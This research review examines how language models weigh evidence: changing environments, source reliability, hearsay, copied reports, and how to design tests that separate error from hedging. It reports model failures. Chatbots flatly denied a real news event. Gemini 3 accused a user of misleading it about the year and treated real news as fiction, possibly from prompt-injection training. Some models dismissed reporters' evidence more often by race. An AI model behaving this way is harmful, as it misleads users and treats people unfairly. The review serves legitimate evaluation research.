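An evaluator could describe Grok's behaviour as under-updating, since it often carried on as before after encountering contrary evidence. However, Grok was relying on a false assumption about how the computer was set up, not failing to track a change over time. The folder was read-only from the start, and the agent never saw the original version. Assuming a normal setup can be reasonable until the first error message appears. After that, an agent needs some reason to think the error was temporary before repeating the same command.

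### Training in stable and changing worlds

Training affects how well models cope with such surprises. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, on ordinary terminal tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3 to 56.9 percent on the original test tasks, but only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent on altered versions of them. When they replaced half the training tasks with altered ones, success on the altered test tasks reached 27.6 percent, with almost no loss on the originals. A model trained only in predictable environments may learn to rely on that predictability.

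Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, studied this effect by varying the rate of change. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to label handwritten characters. Each character had one of two labels, and the correct one could switch between training steps. The prompt showed the same character with a label that had a given probability of being correct. The network could copy that label or rely on what it had stored in its weights, the internal values that training adjusts.

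To test whether the network relied on the prompt or on its weights, the researchers gave it prompts whose labels conflicted with the current ones. Networks trained in changing environments copied the prompt if its labels had been reliable during training. The more stable the environment, the more the networks relied on their weights. When labels flipped more often than about once in 40 steps, the reliability of the prompt mattered most. A second task, in which the network continued a curve from a few noisy points, gave broadly the same result.

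This is what a sensible allowance for change and source reliability would produce, with one exception. When the prompt's labels were always correct, the network kept copying them even if they never changed. Copying was never wrong in that environment, so memorising 1,623 characters would have helped little.

Each network was trained at one rate of change, though, so the experiment does not show that a network can detect a new rate and adjust to it after training. Ku and colleagues also found that the networks' relative reliance on the prompt and on their weights shifted during training. In a fixed environment, the character networks copied the prompt at first and later relied more on their weights. In a moderately changeable environment, some of the curve networks did the opposite. How much a network relies on new information can therefore depend on both its training environment and when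 training stopped.

### Disbelief about events after training

A chatbot faces a similar choice between stored knowledge and the prompt when a user mentions something that happened after its training data end. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports what several chatbots said that morning when asked why the United States had invaded Venezuela. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen". Claude also first said that the event had not happened as of January 2025, when its knowledge ended, but then it searched the web, found ten news sources and summarised the morning's events correctly.

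Wired tested the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those, according to extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. It also tested Perplexity, an AI search service. Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Perplexity also got the news wrong but Gemini did not. Wired called the false answers "expected behavior" given the models' training cutoffs, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they*.

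Those dates explain why a model had no information about the event, but they do not justify denying that it happened. A model whose information about a president is a year old should allow that he may have since died, resigned or lost power. Only doubt about the source could justify rejecting such a report.

ChatGPT did offer reasons of that kind, and Marcus quotes its suggestion that the confusion might come from "sensational headlines" or "social media misinformation". Some doubt was reasonable, because foreign armies very rarely capture presidents. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that this has happened since its training data ended. If users are 100 times as likely to ask about such an event when it has happened, the question raises the probability to 9 percent. If they are 1,000 times as likely, it rises to 50 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but in either case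 the model should say that it doesn't know of the event and check, rather than flatly deny it.

Doubting the source of a report should also, at most, return the listener to what they believed before hearing it, and a model with old information should already have been uncertain about the present. ChatGPT's answer treated an event's absence from its training data as evidence that the event had not happened. That reasoning is sound for major events before the data ends, because they would probably have appeared in it, but not for later events.

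The date is a clearer case, because it is certain to change. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ran only through 2024. When he told it that the year was 2025, it repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove this and suggested that he was trying to mislead it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model had no internet connection at first, and that it accepted the date and apologised once it could see current information. In a TechCrunch report reprinted as BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model describes itself as suffering from "temporal shock".

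Distrusting Karpathy could not justify this answer. People use a chatbot after its training data have been collected, often for a year or more, so a model with data through 2024 should assign most of its probability to 2025 or later before anyone tells it the date. Karpathy's claim was close to the most likely answer.

Gemini's doubts could extend to an entire conversation. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking the model to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. A summary of its reasoning called the material "a purely fictional scenario". The model still edited the text, so a user who saw only the result might not have noticed. In the discussion *Gemini's hypothetical present*, one commenter wondered whether the cause was training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Such attacks often involve persuading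 the model of strange things about its situation.

That is a guess, but it shows how this kind of doubt could arise even if the model updates correctly. Developers can only train a model on dates later than its data by inventing material about the future. If most of the future-dated text in Gemini's training data was invented, treating such text as fiction would have been correct during training and a mistake once people began using the model.

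## Do language models discount sources for good reasons?

Doubt about a source is a good reason for a small update only if the doubt tracks the source's reliability. Researchers have tested whether models' doubts do this by telling models how accurate a source is and measuring how much the models updated on its reports. They have also changed something irrelevant about a source while keeping its reliability fixed.

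### Sources with a stated accuracy

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave four-choice exam questions to two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B. Each prompt described an independent predictor that was correct with probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong answers at random. It then named the predictor's answer. Such a predictor names a given answer with probability r if that answer is right and (1 − r)/3 if it is wrong, so the hint should shift the log-odds of the named answer by

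ln(3r / (1 − r))

The shift is zero at 25 percent, the accuracy of a random guess, and negative below that. The researchers sampled each model's answers to 200 questions many times, with and without the hint, and averaged the shifts:

| Stated accuracy (percent) | Correct shift | Qwen's shift | Gemma's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | negative without limit | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5 | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
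| 25 | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50 | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75 | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95 | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 99 | +5.69 | +4.31 | +1.95 |

If an evaluator tested only the 95 percent predictor, Qwen would look almost perfect (accuracy ratio 0.99) and Gemma would look conservative (0.47). The other rows show that neither model made much use of the stated accuracy. Gemma responded as if every predictor were right 60 to 70 percent of the time, including the one that was always wrong, so its small update at 95 percent was not caution about that source.

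Both models could move away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, with its log-odds falling by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about 0.44 in both. Telling the models not to rely on a hint in a retrieved web page reduced its effect, but they still moved towards the suggested answer.

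Training that rewards agreement could produce this. Guo and colleagues rewarded a tiny transformer equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one, and it learned to follow both. They do not claim that this happened to Qwen and Gemma, and larger models may use stated accuracy better.

### Advice that disagrees

The larger Gemma 3 12B did respond to stated accuracy, but it overreacted when advice contradicted it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it another language model's answer and supposed accuracy, and asked for a final choice. When the prompt hid Gemma's first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it would have moved an ideal observer's, while supporting advice moved it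 1.095 times as far.

With two options, a Bayesian should switch only if its own confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched far more readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which a Bayesian switches | Confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60 percent | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70 percent | 0.70 | 0.96 |

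An adviser who is right half the time on a two-choice question is no better than a coin toss, yet Gemma usually switched to this adviser's answer even when it had 70 percent confidence in its own.

The same model seemed to under-update when it could see its first answer. It changed that answer in 13.1 percent of cases, compared with 32.5 percent when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 0.21, although its own earlier answer was not new evidence.

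The prompt also said that the adviser had been trained on the same dataset. Two such models would probably share many mistakes, so their agreement should count for less than the ideal observer assumed. Gemma instead gave it slightly more weight.

### A reporter whose description changes

In these two studies, models mostly trusted sources too much. But Arnold and colleagues found models giving useful reports no weight. Each model saw a chip from one of two urns, then read another participant's report of a second chip from the same urn. The reports were true 80 percent of the time, but the models weren't told this. Each model estimated the participant's reliability, then combined the report with the chip it had seen.

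Only the description of the participant varied in a way that mattered. The 22 descriptions included "another participant", someone left-handed and "a Black male professor". The researchers ran 660 sessions with each of ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Models often put a reporter's reliability at exactly 0.5, which makes the report uninformative. The widest racial gap was in GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort, which did this for 46 percent of reporters described as Black and 9 percent of those described as white. When it gave any other figure, it rated Black reporters slightly more reliable, at 0.85 against 0.81, so an audit of only those cases would not show that it disregarded Black reporters more often. With 70/30 urns, these figures imply that Luna gave Black reporters' evidence about 63 percent of its proper weight on average, and white reporters' evidence about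 94 percent.

Among the other models, Claude Opus 5 never dismissed a report in this way, while Claude Haiku 4.5 dismissed about three-quarters of reports from both Black and white reporters. GPT-5.6 Terra dismissed reports from white reporters more often. Even irrelevant details about the reporter, such as being left-handed, made dismissal more common.

### Why these refusals are not sensible hedging

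The models' most common explanation was that they had no track record for the participant. This is defensible for someone who considers every reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely, because they will expect a reliability of 0.5, and a single report should then leave their belief unchanged. But that starting point assumes that people who usually name the wrong colour are as common as people who usually name the right one. The explanation also applies equally to every stranger, and Luna had no track record for the white reporters it trusted.

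In one session with a Black professor, Luna said that his race, gender and job had not affected its estimate, then gave him 0.5. A model that ignores a description should treat the person like someone with no description. In the researchers' opening example, the model dismissed an undescribed reporter in 13 percent of sessions, a white schoolboy in 17 percent and a Black schoolboy in 77 percent. An answer of 0.5 treats the boy's report as no more reliable than a coin toss, so it isn't neutral.

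The answers also don't look like doubt that varies by degree. In every configuration, at most 1.4 percent of sessions gave a reliability between 0.5 and 0.6. After accounting for the descriptions, the urns, chips and reports explained less than 2 percent of the remaining variation in dismissals.

Warnings made the problem worse. When Arnold and colleagues told Luna, at low reasoning effort, that the participant's reports were "not always accurate", its dismissal rate rose from 34 to 72 percent for Black reporters and from 13 to 37 percent for white ones. Its average trust in the reporters it assessed fell from 0.83 to 0.77, and a sensible reasoner would also trust everyone a little less. When the researchers told it to treat the description as irrelevant, it dismissed 63 to 93 percent of every group. Luna's racial gap in dismissals was also larger at high reasoning effort (39 points) than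 at low effort (21 points).

Feedback worked much better. In a longer version, the same participant reported twelve chips, and after each report the program scored the model's reliability estimate and then revealed whether the report was true. Luna's average trust rose from 0.51 to 0.76 over the twelve rounds. In four of five configurations, the gap between Black and white reporters with identical records fell below 0.02 by the last rounds. Several models still began by trusting nobody, but this was now closer to a sensible hedge because they treated all reporters alike and updated their estimates as evidence came in.

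Scoring without revealing the truth usually made matters worse. In that condition, Luna dismissed nearly every reporter in the first round and kept its estimate at 0.5 throughout. Under the scoring rule, an estimate of 0.5 guarantees 0.75 points a round, while 0.8 would have earned 0.84 on average but only 0.36 after a false report.

### Misjudging a source and misusing the judgement

Nearly all of Arnold's models applied their stated reliabilities correctly when they combined the evidence, so the error was in the reliabilities themselves. A model that rates a gossip site as highly as a national news agency has misjudged the source, but a model can also rate the site much lower and still update just as much on its reports. Better information about sources would help only with the first problem.

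Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tried to measure both. They asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as the number of pupils per teacher in a given country and year. They then told each model that a named news outlet gave a figure, which was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, and asked again.

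The models barely distinguished between outlets. When the researchers compared two outlets making the same claim about the same question, models moved further for the more reliable one in only 51 or 52 percent of pairs. The size of an update had a correlation of only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were no better at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

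In another condition, the models rated each outlet before updating. Their ratings correlated with published reliability scores at 0.41, so the ratings were only partly accurate. The size of their updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings and at 0.089 with the published scores. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models also fail to apply their own judgements, because 0.46 is far below 1.

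However, even a model that used its ratings perfectly would not reach 1, because how far it should move also depends on how sure it was of its first answer and how far away the outlet's figure is. The 0.46 therefore doesn't show how much of the problem is misuse. An outlet's general reliability may also be a poor guide to whether it has the right figure for school classes in Haiti.

Asking for a rating first did improve the models' use of reliability. Arnold's models also had to state a reliability before using it, and most then used it almost exactly. Models may be more likely to apply what they know about a source when the prompt makes rating its reliability a separate step.

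### Hearsay and track records

A source can be doubtful simply because it is unnamed. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short scene and a statement about it, then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 configurations, models moved 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less in the expected direction when the sentence began "Someone said that". GPT-6.1 Sol's average movement fell by about a fifth, from 25.3 points to 19.9.

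It is reasonable to discount an anonymous remark. Jhang makes no claim about how large the discount should be, because the data record only the direction in which each sentence should move belief. But doubt about the speaker does not easily explain some of the results. Such doubt should weaken the effect of both supporting and opposing sentences. When the sentences became hearsay, however, OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, raised its probabilities much less for supporting ones (4.7 points instead of 14.4) but lowered them just as far as before for opposing ones. Ordinary doubt should also shrink updates without reversing them, yet movements in the wrong direction became more common in several models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, where they rose from 9.2 to 11.7 percent.

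Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models the track records of two villagers who had each made twenty forecasts of whether the river would rise or fall. One was right 18 times and the other 10. A reasoner who starts at 50 percent and estimates each villager's accuracy from a uniform prior should be 86 percent confident in the first villager's next forecast and 50 percent confident in the second's, a gap of 36 points. The models' gaps ranged from 15.5 to 41.1 points, so all of them used the record to some extent.

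The villagers then explained local events, such as a summer fever. When the explanation was natural, such as dirty goat pens, five of the six models gave the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more credence. When it involved spirits, the advantage was at most 6 points. The models gave spiritual claims almost no credence to begin with, which left little room for a difference in points.

To check this, Guan told the models that they were lifelong residents of a village where people believed in spirits. The models then gave spiritual claims a starting probability of 26 to 63 percent. Qwen now gave the forecaster's record as much weight on spiritual claims as on natural ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 still gave the better forecaster only 5 to 9 points more on spiritual claims, compared with 25 to 27 on natural ones.

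It seems sensible to treat skill at river forecasting as weak evidence of knowledge about spirits. It is less clear that this skill is good evidence of knowledge about the causes of fevers. In the original setting, models also trusted the forecaster less about natural causes if he credited his success to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, although his record was the same. This could be reasonable, since someone who misunderstands why his own forecasts work may misunderstand other causes. Guan's experiment has no correct answer that would settle these questions, but it shows that a single reliability score cannot describe how far to trust someone on every subject.

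### Do models notice copies?

News reports often repeat one another. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9 percent of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet, and this is a lower bound. They then showed four models false claims about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. Almost no model accepted a claim without a report. The table gives the percentage accepted with reports:

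| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

Three reprints of one story should persuade a reader about as much as one report, so the third column should match the first. Llama and phi4 treated the reprints as confirmation, and the note had no significant effect on either model. Llama was responding mainly to the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet.

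Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, seems to have become too sceptical. With the note, it trusted three copies less than a single report, and it also rejected every true claim about the invented people. Forcing the model to answer true or false exaggerates this effect. When it could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11 percent of the false claims after one report and none after three copies with the note. Metales and colleagues think the model treats the note as a warning instead of counting sources.

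The strongest models can handle shared origin when the prompt gives them all the numbers. In Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, two sources each produced three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Any single report was right 65 percent of the time. The researchers varied how closely the errors of reports from the same source were related, which changes what three agreeing reports are worth:

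| Correlation between the errors | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The researchers also told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. This is correct when the later reports are copies, but it discards good evidence when the reports' errors are independent. In the independent case, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and the average squared error of their probabilities rose by 0.044. Following the rule exactly would produce an error of almost exactly that size, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect.

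The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 do worse when the errors were independent and better when the reports were copies. An operator who adds such an instruction as a precaution can therefore make a model under-update. News reports are harder to weigh than the reports in this task because they seldom come with a figure for how closely their errors are related, so a model has to work out which ones share a source.

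### When the prompt itself is in doubt

A model may doubt the whole scenario, as Gemini 3 did when it took a newsletter about recent events for fiction. People in the bookbag experiments may have had similar doubts about the experimenter. Whether such doubt justifies a small update depends first on the question. If a prompt asks what follows from drawing eight red chips and four blue ones from a 70/30 bag, the answer is 97 percent even if the bag does not exist. Doubt matters when the question is about the real world and the report might have been made up.

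Suppose a genuine prompt contains a certain news report 1 percent of the time if the event has happened and 0.01 percent of the time if it hasn't. The report then multiplies the odds of the event by 100. An invented prompt contains the report 1 percent of the time either way. The table shows how suspicion changes the value of this report, and of a weaker one that would normally double the odds:

| Share of prompts that are invented | Strong report multiplies the odds by | Weak report multiplies the odds by |
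|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 1 percent | 50 | 2.0 |
| 10 percent | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 50 percent | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Like other doubts about a source, a slight suspicion that the prompt is invented affects a startling report far more than an ordinary one, so it cannot explain why a model under-updates by the same fraction on every report. The suspicion justifies a small update only if it also matches how common invented prompts are where the model is used.

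There is little direct evidence of how much such suspicion shrinks updates, but some of these experiments give indirect evidence. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether models ignored an outlet's reliability because they doubted that the user was quoting it correctly. They told GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that a web search had verified the quotation, or presented the claim as a retrieved snippet. The models were still poor at distinguishing reliable outlets from unreliable ones, so doubt about the user was probably not the main reason.

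In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, a model would have been right to suspect the adviser, because the researchers had invented both the adviser and its answers. A model that suspected this should have updated less than the ideal observer, but Gemma updated much more when the advice opposed it.

Disbelief could explain the flat responses that Guo and colleagues found, because a model that ignored every stated accuracy and treated every predictor as ordinary would update by about the same amount each time. Its responses would be consistent with that assumption, but it would have no good reason for the assumption, since nothing in the prompt suggested that a predictor described as always wrong was usually right.

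## How should a test be built to tell error from hedging?

A single small update has too many possible explanations for an evaluator to diagnose it. A test can therefore put the same system through several situations in which those explanations predict different answers. A system that is hedging sensibly should hedge more, less or not at all as the circumstances change, while an insensitive system's updates stay the same.

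### What four listeners would do

Suppose four listeners hear an assistant call out chips from one of the 70/30 bags. The first is an under-updater, which moves 40 percent as far after each call as an accurate report of a fresh draw would justify, and ignores anything it learns about the assistant. The second allows for change and assumes a 0.1 chance of a swap before each draw. The third doubts the source and assumes the assistant is right 71 percent of the time. The fourth allows for copying and assumes that half the time the assistant repeats its previous call.

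The table shows how far, in log-odds, each listener moves toward the mostly red bag. Rows with percentages show the final probability instead. A dagger marks an answer that another listener in the same row also gives.

| Situation | Under-updater | Allows for change | Doubts the source | Allows for copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "red" | +0.34 † | +0.85 † | +0.34 † | +0.85 † |
| Steady run: tenth "red" in a row | +0.34 † | about 0 | +0.34 † | +0.27 |
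| Reversal: "blue" after ten reds | −0.34 † | −1.69 | −0.34 † | −0.85 |
| Eight reds, then four blues | 80% † | 16% | 80% † | 75% |
| Reordered: four blues, then eight reds | 80% † | 92% | 80% † | 75% |
| Known copy: someone repeats a "red" without looking at a chip | +0.34 | 0 † | 0 † | 0 † |
| Certified source: tenth "red" from an assistant known to make no mistakes | +0.34 | about 0 | +0.85 | +0.27 |

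The under-updater and the doubter agree in the first five rows. Certifying the source tells them apart, because the doubter should then update fully. Using much stronger evidence also tells them apart, because doubt about a source weakens strong evidence most.

Reordering the calls mainly shows whether the system is allowing for change. If it is allowing for copying, its answers will depend on how often the colour changes from one call to the next, so an evaluator should also test sequences in which the colours alternate more often, as well as swapping them around.

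The known-copy test detects only a system that ignores where a report came from. A system that always updates by 40 percent of the correct amount would also pass, because the correct update on a known copy is zero. Passing therefore doesn't show that the system's other updates are the right size.

Shao and colleagues ran a version of this test on current models by replacing one of six reports with either a new report, an exact copy, or a paraphrase. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol updated as much as they should for a new report and treated copies and paraphrases alike. Claude Haiku 5.5 updated 1.2 to 2.8 times as much as it should for a new report. GPT-6 Luna, running without reasoning, showed no reliable response to a new report.

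A test needs separate predictions for each kind of doubt. For example, a listener who suspects that the assistant says "red" whatever comes out of the bag will lose confidence during a long run of reds, unlike the doubter in the table.

### Deciding in advance what counts as an excuse

The evaluator should write down the acceptable explanations, with a range for each, before seeing any answers. If the task's instructions say that the bag never changes, the evaluator might accept a hazard rate of up to 0.02. Without such limits, someone can always find an assumption afterwards that justifies the answers.

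Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, show why it helps to record predictions before running a test. They studied how firmly language models hold beliefs about a coin, and recorded seven predictions for larger models the day before they ran the first of those models. Of the 14 results they could evaluate, eight matched the prediction and six did not. If they had waited until they saw the results, they could easily have found a reason to expect those six.

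### Changing one thing at a time

The evaluator then holds the evidence fixed and varies the hazard rate, the source's reliability or the reports' origin. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) did this for origin in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*. They kept the records' content the same and changed only which records the prompt grouped together. Wrongly splitting a group shifted six models' results by 10 to 33 percentage points, and wrongly merging groups shifted them by 9 to 32 points in the other direction.

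Irrelevant text can affect a model's answers. Metales and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 accepted 71 percent of false claims after three identical reports, but 40 percent when seven reports about other subjects surrounded those three. A test that adds a warning or a track record therefore needs a comparison prompt with an uninformative passage of the same length.

How the information is presented matters too. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 79 percent of the claims when told in a note that the three reports were reprints of one story, but 49 percent when given a table that just listed the same wire-story number beside each report. An evaluator who had tried only the note would have underestimated how well the model could use provenance.

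The system must have some way to learn whichever fact the evaluator changes between cases. Suppose a claim starts at 50 percent probability, and two sources, each right 80 percent of the time, both say it is true. The correct probability is now 80 percent if the second source copied the first, and 94 percent if the two are independent. Someone who sees only the reports must give the same answer in both cases, and even the best compromise, 87 percent, is off by 7 points each time. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves the general result that no rule based on the reports alone can be right in both situations. If the evaluator hides whether the second source copied the first, a wrong answer is not evidence of bad reasoning.

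Change and noise need a design that crosses them, with four blocks that combine low or high change with low or high noise. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* used one in a game where people moved a bucket to catch falling coins. It also simulated learners with part of their reasoning missing:

| Learner | Learning rate when the world changes more | Learning rate when observations are noisier |
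|---|---|---|
| Tracks both | rises | falls |
| Cannot represent noise | rises | rises |
| Cannot represent change | falls | falls |

If an evaluator varied only the rate of change, the learner in the middle row would look perfect. People can resemble this learner. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* varied both the rate of change and the noise, and found that participants learned faster when the world changed more, but also when outcomes were merely noisier.

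The test must also continue after a surprise. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes that a single odd observation cannot show whether it is a freak reading or the start of something new. In its simulations, learning rates were nearly identical at the surprise and separated only as later observations arrived. Some runs should therefore return to the old pattern after one odd value, while others stay with the new one.

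### A world that stays the same

Every test of adaptation needs a stable control, which the study of forgetting by Zhang and colleagues lacked. The researchers could give the same models 100 rolls of a die whose favoured face never changed, and fit a discount factor to those answers as well. A model that adapts should have a factor near 1 in the stable version and a lower one when the die changes often, while a model that just favours the latest part of its prompt would have about the same factor in both.

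In the control, a system that has reason to expect change is not wrong to allow for it at first, but that allowance should fade. Suppose the evaluator reveals after each draw whether anyone swapped the bags, and nobody does so in 50 draws. If the hazard rate were 0.1 per draw, a run of 50 draws without a swap would happen only about one time in 200. A system that still behaves as if the rate were 0.1 is failing to learn from what it has observed.

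### Telling the system and letting it find out

An evaluator can state the hazard rate, reliability or provenance in the prompt, or let the system discover it from feedback. A good test uses both methods, because they can give different results. A system that responds only to the statement can use the information but has trouble inferring it. One that responds only to experience may not believe the statement or may not know how to apply it. If the system responds to neither, that is strong evidence of insensitivity, provided the experience was long enough to be convincing.

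For agents in altered environments, Singh and colleagues measured the benefit of disclosing the change as

share recovered = (success when told − success when not told) / (original success − success when not told)

An evaluator using chips should check that the new hazard rate or reliability changes the correct answer by more than the system's answers usually vary, because otherwise the comparison is uninformative.

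Experience also provides a benchmark for the speed of learning. In the twelve-round experiment by Arnold and colleagues, a reasoner with a uniform prior would have raised its trust in the reporter from 0.50 to about 0.75, almost exactly as GPT-5.6 Luna did. Luna's early caution therefore disappeared at about the right rate.

### How many observations is a belief worth?

The benchmark for a rate, such as a coin's chance of heads, depends on how firmly the reasoner holds its existing belief. Li and colleagues measured this belief weight directly. Their prompt described a coin with an unknown but fixed chance of heads. They gave a model the results of 64 flips, either as a list of every outcome or as only the totals of heads and tails. They then gave it 16 new flips, of which 25 or 75 percent were heads, and asked it to estimate the coin's chance of heads.

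Repeating this with different shares of heads lets the researchers fit a line:

final estimate = c + a × (share of heads in the old flips) + S × (share of heads in the new flips)

Here a shows how strongly the old flips still influence the answer, and S shows how strongly the new ones do. With m new flips, the belief weight is

w = m × a / S

A Bayesian with a uniform prior pools the 64 old flips, the 16 new ones and two imaginary ones, so a = 64/82 ≈ 0.78 and S = 16/82 ≈ 0.20. The old flips have four times the influence of the new ones, so w = 16 × 4 = 64, which correctly matches the number of old flips.

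Because w is a ratio, some faults in how a model reports its beliefs don't affect it. If a model moved all its estimates halfway toward 50 percent, a and S would both halve and w would still be 64.

Across nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the 64 flips were worth 20 to 53 observations as a record and 9 to 151 as a summary. The larger models came no closer to 64 than the smaller ones. The question mattered as well as the format, as four of the models show:

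| Model | Record, asked for heads in the next 100 flips | Summary, same question | Record, asked for the chance that the next flip is heads | Summary, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

On their own, the weights for records could reflect an allowance for change. A reasoner who discounted old flips by a constant factor between about 0.967 and 0.995 would produce weights of 20 to 53. The prompt specified that the coin's chance of heads was fixed, but a model might not have treated it as fixed.

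That defence fails for the summaries. A summary describes the same flips, so a reasoner who thought the coin might have changed would discount both formats equally. Allowing for change also cannot push the weight above 64. A reasoner who distrusted whoever counted the flips might give a summary less weight than a record, but would not give it five times as much, as Qwen3-32B does. Neither kind of caution explains why the weight of the same summary falls from 128 to 42 when the question changes.

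The difference nearly vanished when models reasoned before answering. Three models that wrote out the counts and added the new flips to them gave the old evidence a weight of 58 to 67 in either format. Li and colleagues suggest that models estimate the weight of the evidence behind a belief from the text each time, rather than keeping a running count. In support of this, Qwen3.8-27B's answer followed its written count in 179 of the 183 cases where it miscounted a record in a way that affected the answer.

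Some leading models already do well on this measure. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both formats weights between 58 and 66, though Opus reasons before nearly every answer. GPT-6 Sol gave records a weight of 67 to 72 and summaries only 39 to 49.

An evaluator could test for a sensible allowance by adding a condition in which someone may have replaced the coin. The weight should then fall by the same amount in both formats.

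### Fitting the rival explanations

The evaluator can fit each explanation as a model to the answers from all these conditions. The model of the under-updater has one adjustable number, its accuracy ratio, while the model of the listener who allows for change has a hazard rate. The evaluator chooses the values that best match some of the answers, then compares how well the models predict the rest. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) is a practical introduction to this kind of model fitting.

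A test should compare explanations that involve error as well as those that involve allowing for change. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which models how people revise their opinion of an AI system's accuracy, compares ordinary Bayesian updating with several alternatives. In one, people discount old evidence. In others, they stay anchored to their initial belief or give less weight to evidence that contradicts it.

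Before trusting the best-fitting model, the evaluator should check that the method can identify the right model when it is known. This means simulating answers from each kind of reasoner, fitting every model to them and counting how often the true model fits best. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* did this with 12 models. Nearly all were recoverable, and the two leading candidates, one biased toward good news and the other a rational Bayesian, were not confused with each other. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) also recovered its model's settings from simulated data, then predicted choices not used in the fitting.

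Simulation can reveal a hopeless design before anyone runs the test. Suppose a system's answers scatter around its typical answer with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, and the evaluator already knows that the system moves 0.34 on a chip from the 70/30 bags. No number of further answers with those bags would be enough to tell the under-updater from the doubter. For an 80 percent chance of telling them apart, the evaluator would need about 60 answers with 90/10 bags but only two or three with 99/1 bags.

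### Scoring beliefs where the system will work

Laboratory tests can show why a system makes small updates, but whether those updates are right depends on the environment where people will use the system. The evaluator therefore needs questions from that environment that will eventually have known answers.

Shao and colleagues explain how to compare two versions of a system on such questions without computing the correct probabilities. If b is the correct probability and q is the system's answer, the expected squared error is

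b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The first part is unavoidable uncertainty. It is the same for both versions, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one version's average error from the other's, leaving the difference in how far their answers are from b. Because the outcomes are noisy, the comparison takes more questions than a laboratory test with known probabilities.

This score can disagree with a check on whether the system follows instructions. The instruction to count only each source's earliest report worsened the scores of Opus and Sol, although they obeyed it. When the reports were independent, GPT-6 Luna gave the answer that the rule required in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the required answer was the starting probability. The instruction still reduced Luna's average squared error by 0.014.

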